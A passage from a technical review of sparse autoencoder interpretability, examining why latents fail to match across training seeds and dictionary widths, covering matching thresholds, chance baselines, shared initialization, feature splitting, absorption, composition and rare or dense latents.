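In the example, each combination has weight 1/9 and each colour or shape has weight 1/6, whether latents are weighted equally or by energy. One of the optimal plans sends half the weight of "blue square" to "blue" and half to "square", and splits the other eight combinations the same way. Each combination's weight then goes entirely to its own colour and shape, and no weight is left over despite the unequal widths.

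Bad pairs can still occur, because the plan must assign all the weight. If a group of latents holds 30% of the weight in $A$ and the corresponding group in $B$ holds only 20%, at least 10% of the total must go to unrelated latents. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a penalty that favours spread-out plans, which makes the plan unique but puts some weight on every pair. With activation similarity and a penalty strength of 0.30, which they used in their main small-model comparison, about 4% of the weight of "blue square" would go to colours and shapes it doesn't contain. Adding up the weight that goes to partners above a chosen similarity gives something like a matched share.

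A fraction also depends on which latent's weight you divide by. In one pair of small dictionaries that Suvorikova and colleagues examined, two latents both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only about 55% of the receiving latent's weight.

The table gives the counts for the coloured shapes under the rules that use a threshold.

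| Assignment and similarity | Threshold | Unmatched combinations (of 9) | Unmatched colours and shapes (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, decoder cosine | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour, decoder cosine | 0.75 | 9 | 6 |
| Mutual nearest neighbour, decoder cosine | 0.70 | 6 | 3 |
| One-to-one, decoder cosine | 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour, activation similarity | 0.70 | 9 | 6 |
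| Nearest neighbour, causal similarity | 0.70 | 9 | 6 |

On real SAEs of equal width, the assignment method matters much less than this. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching agreed on 97.8% of the latents that at least one of them matched. Paulo and Belrose found that the methods agree because, for most latents, the Hungarian partner was the nearest neighbour. The exceptions were latents like $a_1$ and $a_2$, whose nearest neighbour had another partner.

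When two decompositions have the same width, differ only in seed, and are compared by decoder cosine with a threshold of 0.7, the one-to-one constraint creates very few unmatched latents. This doesn't carry over to unequal widths, where one-to-one matching must leave some of the larger decomposition's latents unmatched. The effect of changing the similarity measure is a separate question that this comparison doesn't address.

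In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) matched latents by mutual nearest neighbours with a threshold of 0.7. Only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents matched between seeds, across SAEs for three small Gemma and Llama models. The strict matching rule probably doesn't fully explain why so few matched. Limited training data may also contribute, since they trained each SAE on activations from just 1.5 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found similarly few matches for BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million.

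### Choosing the threshold

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, just wider than the 45 degrees between a direction and an equal mixture of it with one perpendicular direction. This is why the coloured shapes are so sensitive to the threshold. If a latent combines two perpendicular parts in any proportion, its cosine with the larger part is at least 0.707. Nearest-neighbour matching at 0.7 therefore counts every such combination as shared, provided the other dictionary contains both parts exactly. An equal mixture of three perpendicular parts has a cosine of only 0.577 with each and stays unmatched, so the number of parts alone can determine whether a combination looks like a new latent or a familiar one.

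The choice of threshold would matter little in trained dictionaries if similarities fell into two well-separated groups. Paulo and Belrose found two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. But the average similarity was 0.72 for pairs on which their encoder and decoder assignments agreed, and 0.33 for the rest. An average of 0.72 is so close to the threshold that it suggests a fair number of the agreed pairs fall just below it, and their rule counts the latents in those pairs as unmatched.

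Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several SAE types on GPT-2. As it rose, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable latents grew for every type, as expected. The order of the types stayed the same, so comparing SAE types is safer than relying on any single percentage. The threshold also changes which latents count as stable or unstable, which matters for studies that describe what unstable latents are like.

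One way to judge a threshold is to check what a match at that level guarantees. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a set of vectors), DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair 128 latents from each SAE with latents in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first latent from the encoder's activations, separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first latent.

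| Setting | All pairs that passed | Strong pairs that passed | Weak pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) | 0 of 2,048 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) | 0 of 1,222 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half the width | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) | 0 of 544 |

A pair is strong if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7, and weak otherwise. By this test, the usual threshold hid disagreement but did not create it. Between 11% and 41% of the strong pairs had clearly different effects, and none of the 3,814 weak pairs was a good substitute.

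The algebra explains why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where one removes the latents, Li shows that the error of a pair is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the overall size of the partner's activations relative to the original's. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the best possible $r$ is $c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1 - c^2\rho^2$. To get this down to 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.866. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't achieve that even if they fire in perfect proportion. For "blue square" and "blue" the error is 1.5. Removing nothing at all would give an error of 1, so "blue" is worse than useless as a substitute, because it also fires on blue circles and blue triangles.

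Predicting the outcome of the full test from this error at the edited layer gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added that analysis after seeing the results, but it held up on new images and on a second sample of latents. A simpler rule that used only the two cosines, with a decoder threshold of 0.96, was wrong for at most 86 pairs. Weight geometry can therefore identify good substitutes, but only with a threshold much higher than 0.7. These SAEs were also small and trained on only 4,000 images, so it is an open question whether the same numbers apply to language models.

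### What chance alone produces

Any two sets of directions have some similarity by accident. To find out how much, take two random directions in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine averages zero and varies with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $F$ such values is at most roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$ standard deviations, so the best cosine between one latent and $F$ random directions is at most about

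$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

If a dictionary's 16,384 latents were random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the highest cosine similarity between a given latent and any of them would be about 0.16. This is too low for chance to make an unmatched latent look matched at a threshold of 0.7.

The margin is smaller in spaces with fewer dimensions. The formula gives 0.36 for 64 latents in 64 dimensions, the size of the smallest dictionaries that Suvorikova and colleagues trained. The formula also assumes that the directions spread evenly over the whole space. If 16,384 directions were confined to 100 dimensions, the value would be 0.44.

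Chance matters more for average scores than for counts above a threshold. Choi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs in one synthetic test on data with 12,288 known directions in 768 dimensions. After Hungarian matching, the learned directions had an average cosine of 0.181 with the true ones, only slightly above the 0.157 that the formula gives for random directions. The activations had a correlation of only 0.023 with the true ones, which confirmed that the SAEs had failed to recover the features.

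*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) argues for reporting every stability score next to the score of a random dictionary. In experiments with limited compute, reconstruction could look as if training had finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement in activations and in effects on the network lagged behind. Someone who checked only the reconstruction loss might therefore attribute many unmatched latents to the network when they resulted from insufficient training.

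Activation similarity needs its own baseline. If two latents fire independently, each at a constant strength, on shares $p_j$ and $p_k$ of the tokens, their similarity is $\sqrt{p_j p_k}$. This is 0.01 when each fires on 1% of tokens, but 0.8 when each fires on 80%, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. Matching rules based on activations can therefore hide unmatched latents among the few that fire on almost every token.

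Random directions are also a weak baseline, because an SAE might produce repeatable directions even from input without learned structure. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with randomly initialized weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. Most of the stability they measured on the trained GPT-2 must therefore come from what the network learned. Automatically generated explanations distinguished the trained network from the random one much less well, since latents from the random network could still get high scores.

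Li used a similar control for causal effects, keeping the trained SAEs but shuffling the partners among the sampled latents. None of the resulting 4,608 wrong pairs passed.

### Two dictionaries with the same starting weights

All of these baselines assume that the two dictionaries were initialized independently. If both SAEs start from the same random weights, latents with the same index start with the same direction, and some of that agreement can survive training.

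Suppose training turns both copies of a latent away from their shared starting direction by an angle $\theta$. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated turns are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the copies is about $\cos^2\theta$. This stays above 0.7 as long as $\theta$ is below 33 degrees, so the rule can still match two copies that have each moved considerably in unrelated directions. A latent that dies early in both runs hardly moves, so its copies would have a cosine near 1 without having learned anything.

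In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and took their success as a sign that features persist from layer to layer. Paulo and Belrose questioned this matching because the Gemma Scope SAEs share a single seed, which could inflate the agreement between layers. Some agreement would be expected even without a shared seed, because the residual stream carries much of its content forward unchanged. To find out how much of the agreement is real, one would have to match SAEs of the two layers that started from different seeds.

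A shared start may also explain a surprising result from Borobia and colleagues, who found far more matching latents between SAEs of two different networks than between two SAEs of the same network. They compared SAEs trained on language models before and after pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Two SAEs trained on the original Gemma 3 1B with different seeds shared only 2.7% of their latents, but 83.9% matched between the original model and one with 20% of its weights removed.

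Borobia and colleagues take the gap to mean that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If the SAE for the pruned model also started from seed 0, the shared seed could account for most of the 83.9%. The decline under heavier pruning, to 17.3% with 60% of the weights removed, would still be informative, because every comparison would share that seed.

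Their most surprising finding would need checking, though. In one condition, 76% of the fifth of latents that fire least often survived pruning, compared with 15% of the fifth that fire most often. A latent that seldom fires receives few updates in training, so it may match its copy simply because neither has changed much since initialization.

### The choice of evaluation text

Decoder and encoder cosines depend only on the SAEs' weights. Activation and causal similarity also depend on the input text, so a latent can be unmatched on one text and matched on another.

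The activation similarity between two latents can change with the text used to measure it, even when the dictionaries stay the same. In the example, the similarity between "blue" and "blue square" is the square root of the share of blue objects that are squares. When all combinations are equally common, this share is a third and the similarity is 0.577. If half of the blue objects in the text are squares, the similarity rises to 0.707 and the pair passes a threshold of 0.70. If every blue object is a square, the two latents can't be told apart by their activations.

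Suvorikova and colleagues measured this effect on five SAEs of TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. For each of the ten pairs of SAEs, they computed the cost of the best transport plan on stories about animals and on stories about family. The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family, and every pair had a higher cost on family. About 64% of the difference came from changes in how much energy each latent carried, and the other 36% from changes in which latents fired together.

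The assignment method affects whether a researcher notices such a shift. The difference between the topics was 15 standard errors from zero with energy-weighted transport, 6.9 with nearest-neighbour matching and only 1.1 with Hungarian matching. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the methods estimate different quantities, so these figures don't rank them by sensitivity. But a researcher who used only Hungarian matching would have concluded that the topic made no difference.

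The overall effect is small, at 2.6% of the average cost, and didn't appear consistently in larger models. With ten seeds each, the difference between topics was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. Individual latents can still shift when the average doesn't, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In TinyStories-1M, the share of weight going to particular partners differed between the topics in 91 of 120 tests. When a few unusual documents strongly influenced such estimates, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so much less often.

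## Does the other dictionary hold the same content in a different arrangement?

Even with a sensible matching rule, a latent can go unmatched because the other dictionary divides the same content differently, as in the example of the coloured shapes. There are at least four such arrangements:

- In splitting, one dictionary has a general latent and the other has several narrower ones, each covering some of the same tokens.
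- In absorption, a specific latent takes over a general latent's contribution on certain tokens, and the general latent stops firing there.
- In composition, a latent's direction is a combination of directions that the other dictionary keeps separate.
- With different axes, both dictionaries cover the same subspace but use different directions to do it.

### Splitting

Leask and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, which encodes data as strings of characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

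Suvorikova and colleagues model the simplest version. A parent latent in $A$ fires with strength $z$. Dictionary $B$ divides the tokens into groups, and child $i$ fires only on group $i$, with the same strength $z$. The parent and children share one decoder direction, so every decoder cosine is 1 and the two reconstructions are identical.

The activation similarity is lower. Let $m$ be the parent's energy, $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, and let $m_i$ be the part of it that falls on group $i$, which is also the child's energy. The product of the two activations is $z^2$ on group $i$ and zero elsewhere, so its average is $m_i$. Therefore

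$$\rho = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m \, m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

The activation similarity between a child latent and its parent is the square root of the child's share of the parent's energy. It is 0.707 for each of two equal children and 0.577 for each of three. If one child has 90% of the energy and the other 10%, the values are 0.949 and 0.316. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts an even split in two and rejects an even split in three. A nearest-neighbour rule on decoder directions accepts all the children, while one-to-one matching pairs the parent with only one of them.

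In this small model, optimal transport sends a share $m_i/m$ of the parent's weight to child $i$ whether or not the children are related to the parent. The parent is the only latent on its side, so the row and column totals determine the plan. Evidence for a split therefore has to come from the similarities, or from a full comparison in which the parent and children could also be matched to other latents.

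In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature split between two latents in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Both latents had encoder directions that aligned with a linear classifier for words starting with "L", but one fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and the other on those beginning with a capital "L". To measure the split, they trained a second classifier to recognize "L" words from the activation of one latent, then from two. Adding the second latent clearly raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. There was no such increase for "N". Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, such splits were more common when fewer latents were active per token.

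Real child latents are unlikely to share exactly the same direction, because splitting would then neither reduce the number of active latents nor improve reconstruction. A larger dictionary benefits when each child adds its own component to the shared direction. If that component is perpendicular to the shared part and slightly longer than it, the child's decoder cosine with the parent falls below 0.7, and a decoder rule also misses the relationship.

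### Absorption

Suppose a network has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", so the second occurs only when the first does. If the features are perpendicular unit vectors, an SAE with a latent for each needs two active latents on "short", with a total activation of 2. It could instead merge the two directions into one latent with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Merging reduces the L1 penalty, and it also helps when the number of active latents is limited. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include that feature twice.

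Chanin and colleagues produced this behaviour in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, while keeping feature 1's overall frequency the same. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined both features. The two independent features were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

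Chanin and colleagues' clearest real example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with "S" but not on "short". On that token, latent 1085 fires instead, and removing it damages the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent does. They had trained a linear classifier to detect words starting with "S", and when they took the classifier's direction out of latent 1085 before removing the latent, the effect disappeared, which shows that the latent for "short" was carrying the information about the first letter.

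Suvorikova and colleagues' transport plan can illustrate this for two dictionaries, $A$ and $B$. Let $A$ have separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", while $B$ has a merged latent for "short" and a general latent that fires on the other "S" words. Suppose a text has ten "S" words, two of which are "short", and each feature has strength 1 when present. Summed over the text, the energies in $A$ are 10 for "starts with S" and 2 for "short". In $B$ they are 8 for the general latent and $2 \times (\sqrt{2})^2 = 4$ for the merged one. Each table entry gives the activation similarity, followed by the energy that the best plan transports.

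| | B: other "S" words | B: merged "short" |
|---|---|---|
| A: "starts with S" | 0.894; 8 units | 0.447; 2 units |
| A: "short" | 0; 0 units | 1; 2 units |

Write $\varphi$ for the share of the general latent's energy that $B$'s merged latent has absorbed, here 0.2. The similarities in the top row are $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ and $\sqrt{\varphi}$. With the totals fixed, the only freedom left is to send some amount $t$ from $A$'s "short" to $B$'s general latent and rearrange the other entries to compensate. Each unit of $t$ changes the cost by

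$$2 + 2\sqrt{1-\varphi} - 2\sqrt{\varphi}$$

This is about 2.89 in the example and positive for any $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, so the best choice is $t = 0$. The general latent then sends exactly the fraction $\varphi$ of its weight to the merged latent, so the plan can be used to read off how much was absorbed. The result assumes that the two features have proportional strengths wherever both occur. It also holds only for these four latents on their own and without the penalty that favours spread-out plans, though it is still approximately true when that penalty is small.

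Absorption can make a decoder rule match the wrong latents if the general feature is the stronger one. If the general feature contributes twice as much as the specific feature on "short", the merged direction has a cosine of 0.894 with "starts with S" and only 0.447 with "short". At a threshold of 0.7, the rule matches $B$'s merged latent to $A$'s "starts with S" and leaves $A$'s "short" unmatched, even though the merged latent fires on exactly the same tokens as "short".

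The Gemma example is much milder. Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, and it contributes as much "starts with S" as latent 6510 normally does only because it fires about five times as strongly. Removing a component that small would leave a direction with a cosine of 0.993 to the original. The general latent is also fairly unlikely to become unmatched, since its activation similarity stays above 0.7 until it has lost more than half its energy. Absorption of this kind can make a latent an unreliable detector even though it still has a match.

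It is hard to tell how often the stronger kind occurs. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones, so dictionaries of different widths would have different gaps. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one absorbing latent dominates and the general latents don't activate at all. It also covers only first letters, where every word belongs to an obvious hierarchy.

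### What a transport fraction can and can't distinguish

Fractions alone don't identify the arrangement, as the two latents that respond to "mom", "dad" and "my" show. On stories about family, Suvorikova and colleagues report the two fractions as 98.75% of latent 21's weight in one SAE and 54.76% of latent 13's weight in the other. Latent 21 must then have about $54.76/98.75 \approx 55\%$ as much weight as latent 13.

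At least three accounts would fit. Latent 13 could be a parent and latent 21 one of its children. Latent 13 could have absorbed another feature that is present whenever latent 21 fires, much as the merged "short" receives all the weight of $A$'s "short" and half its own total from elsewhere. Or the two could have the same content, with latent 13 holding a larger share of its dictionary's energy. In idealized form, these accounts predict different similarities:

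| Account of the pair | Activation similarity | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 21 is one part of a split | 0.74 | 1 |
| Latent 13 has absorbed another feature | 1 | 0.74 |
| Same content, different share of energy | 1 | 1 |

The value 0.74 is the square root of 0.55 in both cases. Determining which account is right therefore requires both similarities as well as the fractions. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fractions don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

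### Composition

When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths, they found latents in the larger one that resembled several latents in the smaller one at once. This suggested that the larger dictionary was combining units that the smaller one kept apart. To test the idea, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Each direction $d_i$ plays the part that an activation vector plays in an ordinary SAE:

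$$d_i \approx b + \sum_k g_k(d_i)\, v_k$$

The $v_k$ are the directions of the meta-latents, and the strengths $g_k$ are nonnegative and mostly zero. The training data were 49,152 directions from one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction.

Many of the decompositions are easy to understand. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The last looks like absorption, with a spelling feature folded into a latent for a particular name. Others are odder, such as the latent for the Android operating system, which involves mobile phones and operating systems but also Californian cities.

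To check the interpretations on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the other four options described random latents, so a rough sense of the topic would often be enough. The meta-latent descriptions were also based on the latents that use them, including the one being tested, which could leak information about the answer. This leak is probably small for most meta-latents, because each is active for about 85 latents on average.

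For unmatched latents, it matters more whether the other dictionary contains the parts, and the evidence for this is better. The meta-latents were similar to the latents of ordinary SAEs of comparable width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The directions in a smaller dictionary therefore serve as parts nearly as well as directions learned for that purpose.

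The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would explain about 8% at most. But the unexplained 44.53% is substantial, because it corresponds to a typical remainder about two thirds as long as the direction itself ($\sqrt{0.4453} \approx 0.67$).

That leftover could be further parts of the latent that the decomposition missed because only four meta-latents could be active. It could also be something specific to the latent, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, or random variation from training. A larger meta-SAE would help with the first possibility. One could separate the other two by decomposing the same latent in dictionaries trained from several seeds and checking whether its leftover stays the same.

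The explained part may not all be composition. If a family of split latents clusters around one shared direction, each with a cosine of 0.745 to it, a single meta-latent for that direction would explain 55% of their squared length. Leask and colleagues also decomposed the whole dictionary, including latents with close copies in smaller SAEs. Those latents should be the easiest to explain, so for unmatched latents alone, the share explained may be lower than their figure.

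The leftover also makes a composite latent harder to match than an exact mixture. If 55% of the latent's squared length divides evenly among four perpendicular parts, its cosine with each part is 0.37, compared with 0.5 without the leftover.

### Different axes in the same subspace

So far, at least one dictionary has had latents that correspond to recognizable units. Two dictionaries can also cover the same subspace with directions that have no particular relation to each other. Suppose $A$ has three latents along the perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. In these coordinates, let $B$ have the directions

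$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$$

The latents in $A$ and those in $B$ are two sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. But the highest cosine between any latent in $A$ and any latent in $B$ is 0.667, so all six latents are unmatched at a threshold of 0.7.

Whether training can distinguish the two dictionaries depends on how the activations are distributed. On the vector $(1, 1, 1)$, each dictionary uses three latents at strength 1. More generally, whenever all three of $A$'s latents fire at similar strengths, $B$ can reconstruct the vector exactly with the same total activation. On the vector $(1, 0, 0)$, $A$ needs one latent, while $B$ would need all three, one of them with a negative activation that an SAE can't produce. Sparsity therefore favours $A$'s axes if $A$'s features often occur alone, but gives little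 preference for either dictionary if they nearly always occur together.

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens are an obvious place to look for the same content in a different arrangement. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens and found that the subspace they span was robust to the SAE's random seed, although the individual latents were not.

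Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give evidence that this subspace is a property of the network. They removed it from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents had no comparable effect, so the dense latents are unlikely to be just a by-product of SAE training.

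Sun and colleagues also found that most very dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. They acknowledge that the learned directions may span the network's true dense representations without lining up with them, because dense latents fire together so often. As in the example above, sparsity then does little to favor one set of directions over another. Dense latents can't account for most unmatched latents, though, because the paper's counts imply only about 105 dense latents at layer 25, in a dictionary of many thousands.

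### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the same thing happens on a larger scale among the unstable latents of their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. Their first piece of evidence is that these latents occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones. They measured this with the effective rank, which describes how evenly a set of directions spreads over the available dimensions. Put the decoder directions into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure the spread along each of its principal axes, and let $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$. The effective rank is

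$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The effective rank of a set of directions equals $r$ if the directions spread equally over $r$ perpendicular axes and not at all over the rest. Larger sets tend to have higher effective rank, so the comparison used sets of equal size.

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 | In dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
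| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

The second piece of evidence is that different seeds agree on where the unstable latents lie. Let $P_a$ project onto the leading $r$ principal axes of the unstable latents in seed $a$, and let $X_s$ contain the unstable decoder directions of seed $s$. The share of $X_s$ that seed $a$'s axes capture is

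$$\frac{\|P_a X_s\|^2}{\|X_s\|^2}$$

This was close to the share captured by seed $s$'s own axes. A linear classifier trained on one seed to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked almost as well on another seed. Its F1 score was around 0.7, whereas calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2 if a tenth of latents are unstable.

These results show that unstable latents tend to lie in a particular region of activation space, which is hard to explain if they are arbitrary directions. But they don't show that two dictionaries hold the same content there. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions is a weak constraint, since a random direction has 60% of its squared length inside it on average. The subspace also has plenty of room for unrelated latents. If 16,384 random directions were confined to its 451 dimensions, the best cosine between a given latent and any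 of them would be at most about 0.21, compared with 0.16 in the full space.

Being able to combine one dictionary's unstable latents to produce the other's is weak evidence that the two hold the same content. About 1,600 latents are unstable in the main GPT-2 setting, and that many directions will generally span all 768 dimensions, so combining them with positive and negative coefficients can produce any vector. An SAE can only add a few latents at a time, with nonnegative strengths, and the subspace results don't test whether a combination within those limits exists.

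Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model to test whether a shared subspace could make latents unstable. It has 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation vector is the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, with reappearance probabilities near 1. The probability was only about 0.25 for the features in the plane, although the subspace of the corresponding latents overlapped across seeds more than chance would predict.

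This fits the proposed mechanism, but 0.25 is surprisingly low for a plane. Two directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so a random direction has a 25% chance of matching one other random direction, but a 99.7% chance of matching at least one of 20. If the paper's usual threshold of 0.7 applies here, either each SAE placed only about one latent in the plane, or many of the latents meant to cover the plane pointed partly outside it. In the second case, the instability would involve more than a different choice of axes within the plane.

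A further test on the synthetic data suggests that the true axes were recoverable. Gerasimov and colleagues took examples in which exactly one unstable latent fired and added its contribution back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has rebuilt the general features correctly, the result should be close to the true feature from the plane. Clustering these vectors gave directions that were substantially closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. But explained variance didn't rise when the researchers held these directions fixed in the decoder and retrained the encoder, so optimizing reconstruction did not push the SAE toward the true axes.

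The plane also takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, about 6%, whereas the unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective rank of around 60% of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues use the synthetic model to show that a shared low-dimensional subspace can produce unstable latents, and state that they haven't shown that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

A more direct test is to sum the contributions of each seed's unstable latents on every token and compare the sums. If the two seeds' unstable latents represent the same content along different axes, the sums should nearly agree on every token, even though no individual latents match. If the sums differ by about as much as their own size, the content must be elsewhere in the second dictionary's decomposition, such as in its matched latents or its reconstruction error.

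## Are unmatched latents noise or rare features?

A latent can lack a counterpart because it is noise, or because it captures a rare feature that only some training runs pick up. "Noise" can mean at least three things here: the tokens on which the latent fires have nothing recognizable in common, removing the latent doesn't change the network's output, or the latent doesn't recur in an SAE trained from a different seed. A latent can be noise in one of these senses but not the others.

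The latent for Supreme Court citations had no counterpart in the other seed, but its trigger is clear. A latent could also have a clear trigger and recur in every seed without affecting the model's output. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained SAEs on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model whose MLP output has only 512 dimensions. Three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space therefore can't influence anything the model computes afterwards. The SAE still has to reconstruct those dimensions, and a latent that lies entirely within them has no effect on the output.

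### Firing frequency and energy

If unmatched latents capture rare features, they should fire rarely. The 96-seed study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that they do on average, with unstable latents firing on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. More of the stable latents also fire very strongly.

But 0.18% is still about one token in 560, or 1.8 million of the 1 billion training tokens. All 96 SAEs were also trained on the same tokens in the same order, so no run lacked examples of a trigger this common. If unstable latents do capture features, the runs must differ in which features they represent with their limited number of latents.

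Most latents that go unmatched in a single pairing probably fire more often than this. With 64 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens. To give that average, the 38% of latents that are neither stable nor unstable must fire on about 0.38% of tokens, nearly as often as the stable ones. They make up at least half of the unmatched latents in an average pairing. So unless the least reproducible of them are also much rarer than the rest, rarity can't explain most unmatched latents in a comparison of two GPT-2 SAEs.

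The pattern on Pythia-160M is more mixed. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent of one SAE fired over 10 million tokens and compared this with the number of other seeds, out of eight, in which it had a partner. The latents that fired most often had partners in all eight, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents with partners in every seed, and over much of the range, latents with higher similarity fired less often. Some of the frequent unmatched latents could be dense latents that cover a shared subspace along different axes, but there are probably too few of those to explain the whole pattern.

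Activation energy reflects how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the latents of each SAE by energy and divided them into groups holding about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. They then measured each group's contribution to the transport cost between seeds, which is high when energy has to move between latents that fire on different tokens. Across three models and two widths, the group with 10% of the energy accounted for 28 to 40% of the cost, and the group with half the energy for only 16 to 29%. Per unit of energy, the lowest-energy latents therefore contributed about three to four times as much to the mismatch between seeds as the dictionary as a whole.

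The group with half the energy has only 2 to 16 latents, depending on the model. These latents fire in most documents, often on punctuation and function words. Part of the contrast is therefore between a few dominant latents, which are easy to find in every run, and the thousands in the rest of the dictionary.

The penalty that favours spread-out plans may also exaggerate the contrast. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared Pythia SAEs with themselves, less than 30% of the weight went from latents to their own copies, whereas all of it would have without the penalty. The penalty spreads weight partly in proportion to the energy of the receiving latents, so weak latents probably lose more of their weight to unrelated partners. Subtracting the cost each group incurs when an SAE is compared with itself would help. The cost shares for the three groups also have no confidence intervals.

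### An ultra-rare cluster that recurred

Some latents are much rarer than these. In Nanda's SAE, which had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. They formed a separate cluster, well below the frequencies of the other latents, and those that Nanda inspected had no recognizable trigger. The reconstruction preserved 92% of the MLP layer's effect on the model's predictions with the cluster and 91% without it.

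These latents had nearly identical encoder directions, although they look like noise because they had no clear trigger and almost no effect. In the cluster, 97.5% of latents had an encoder direction with a cosine above 0.95 with the cluster's average, and 95% fired at once on one input. When Nanda trained another SAE from a different seed, it developed a similar cluster whose average encoder direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the first cluster's. A rule that compared only encoders would therefore match nearly all of these latents, but because their decoder directions were scattered, a rule that compared decoders would probably leave many unmatched.

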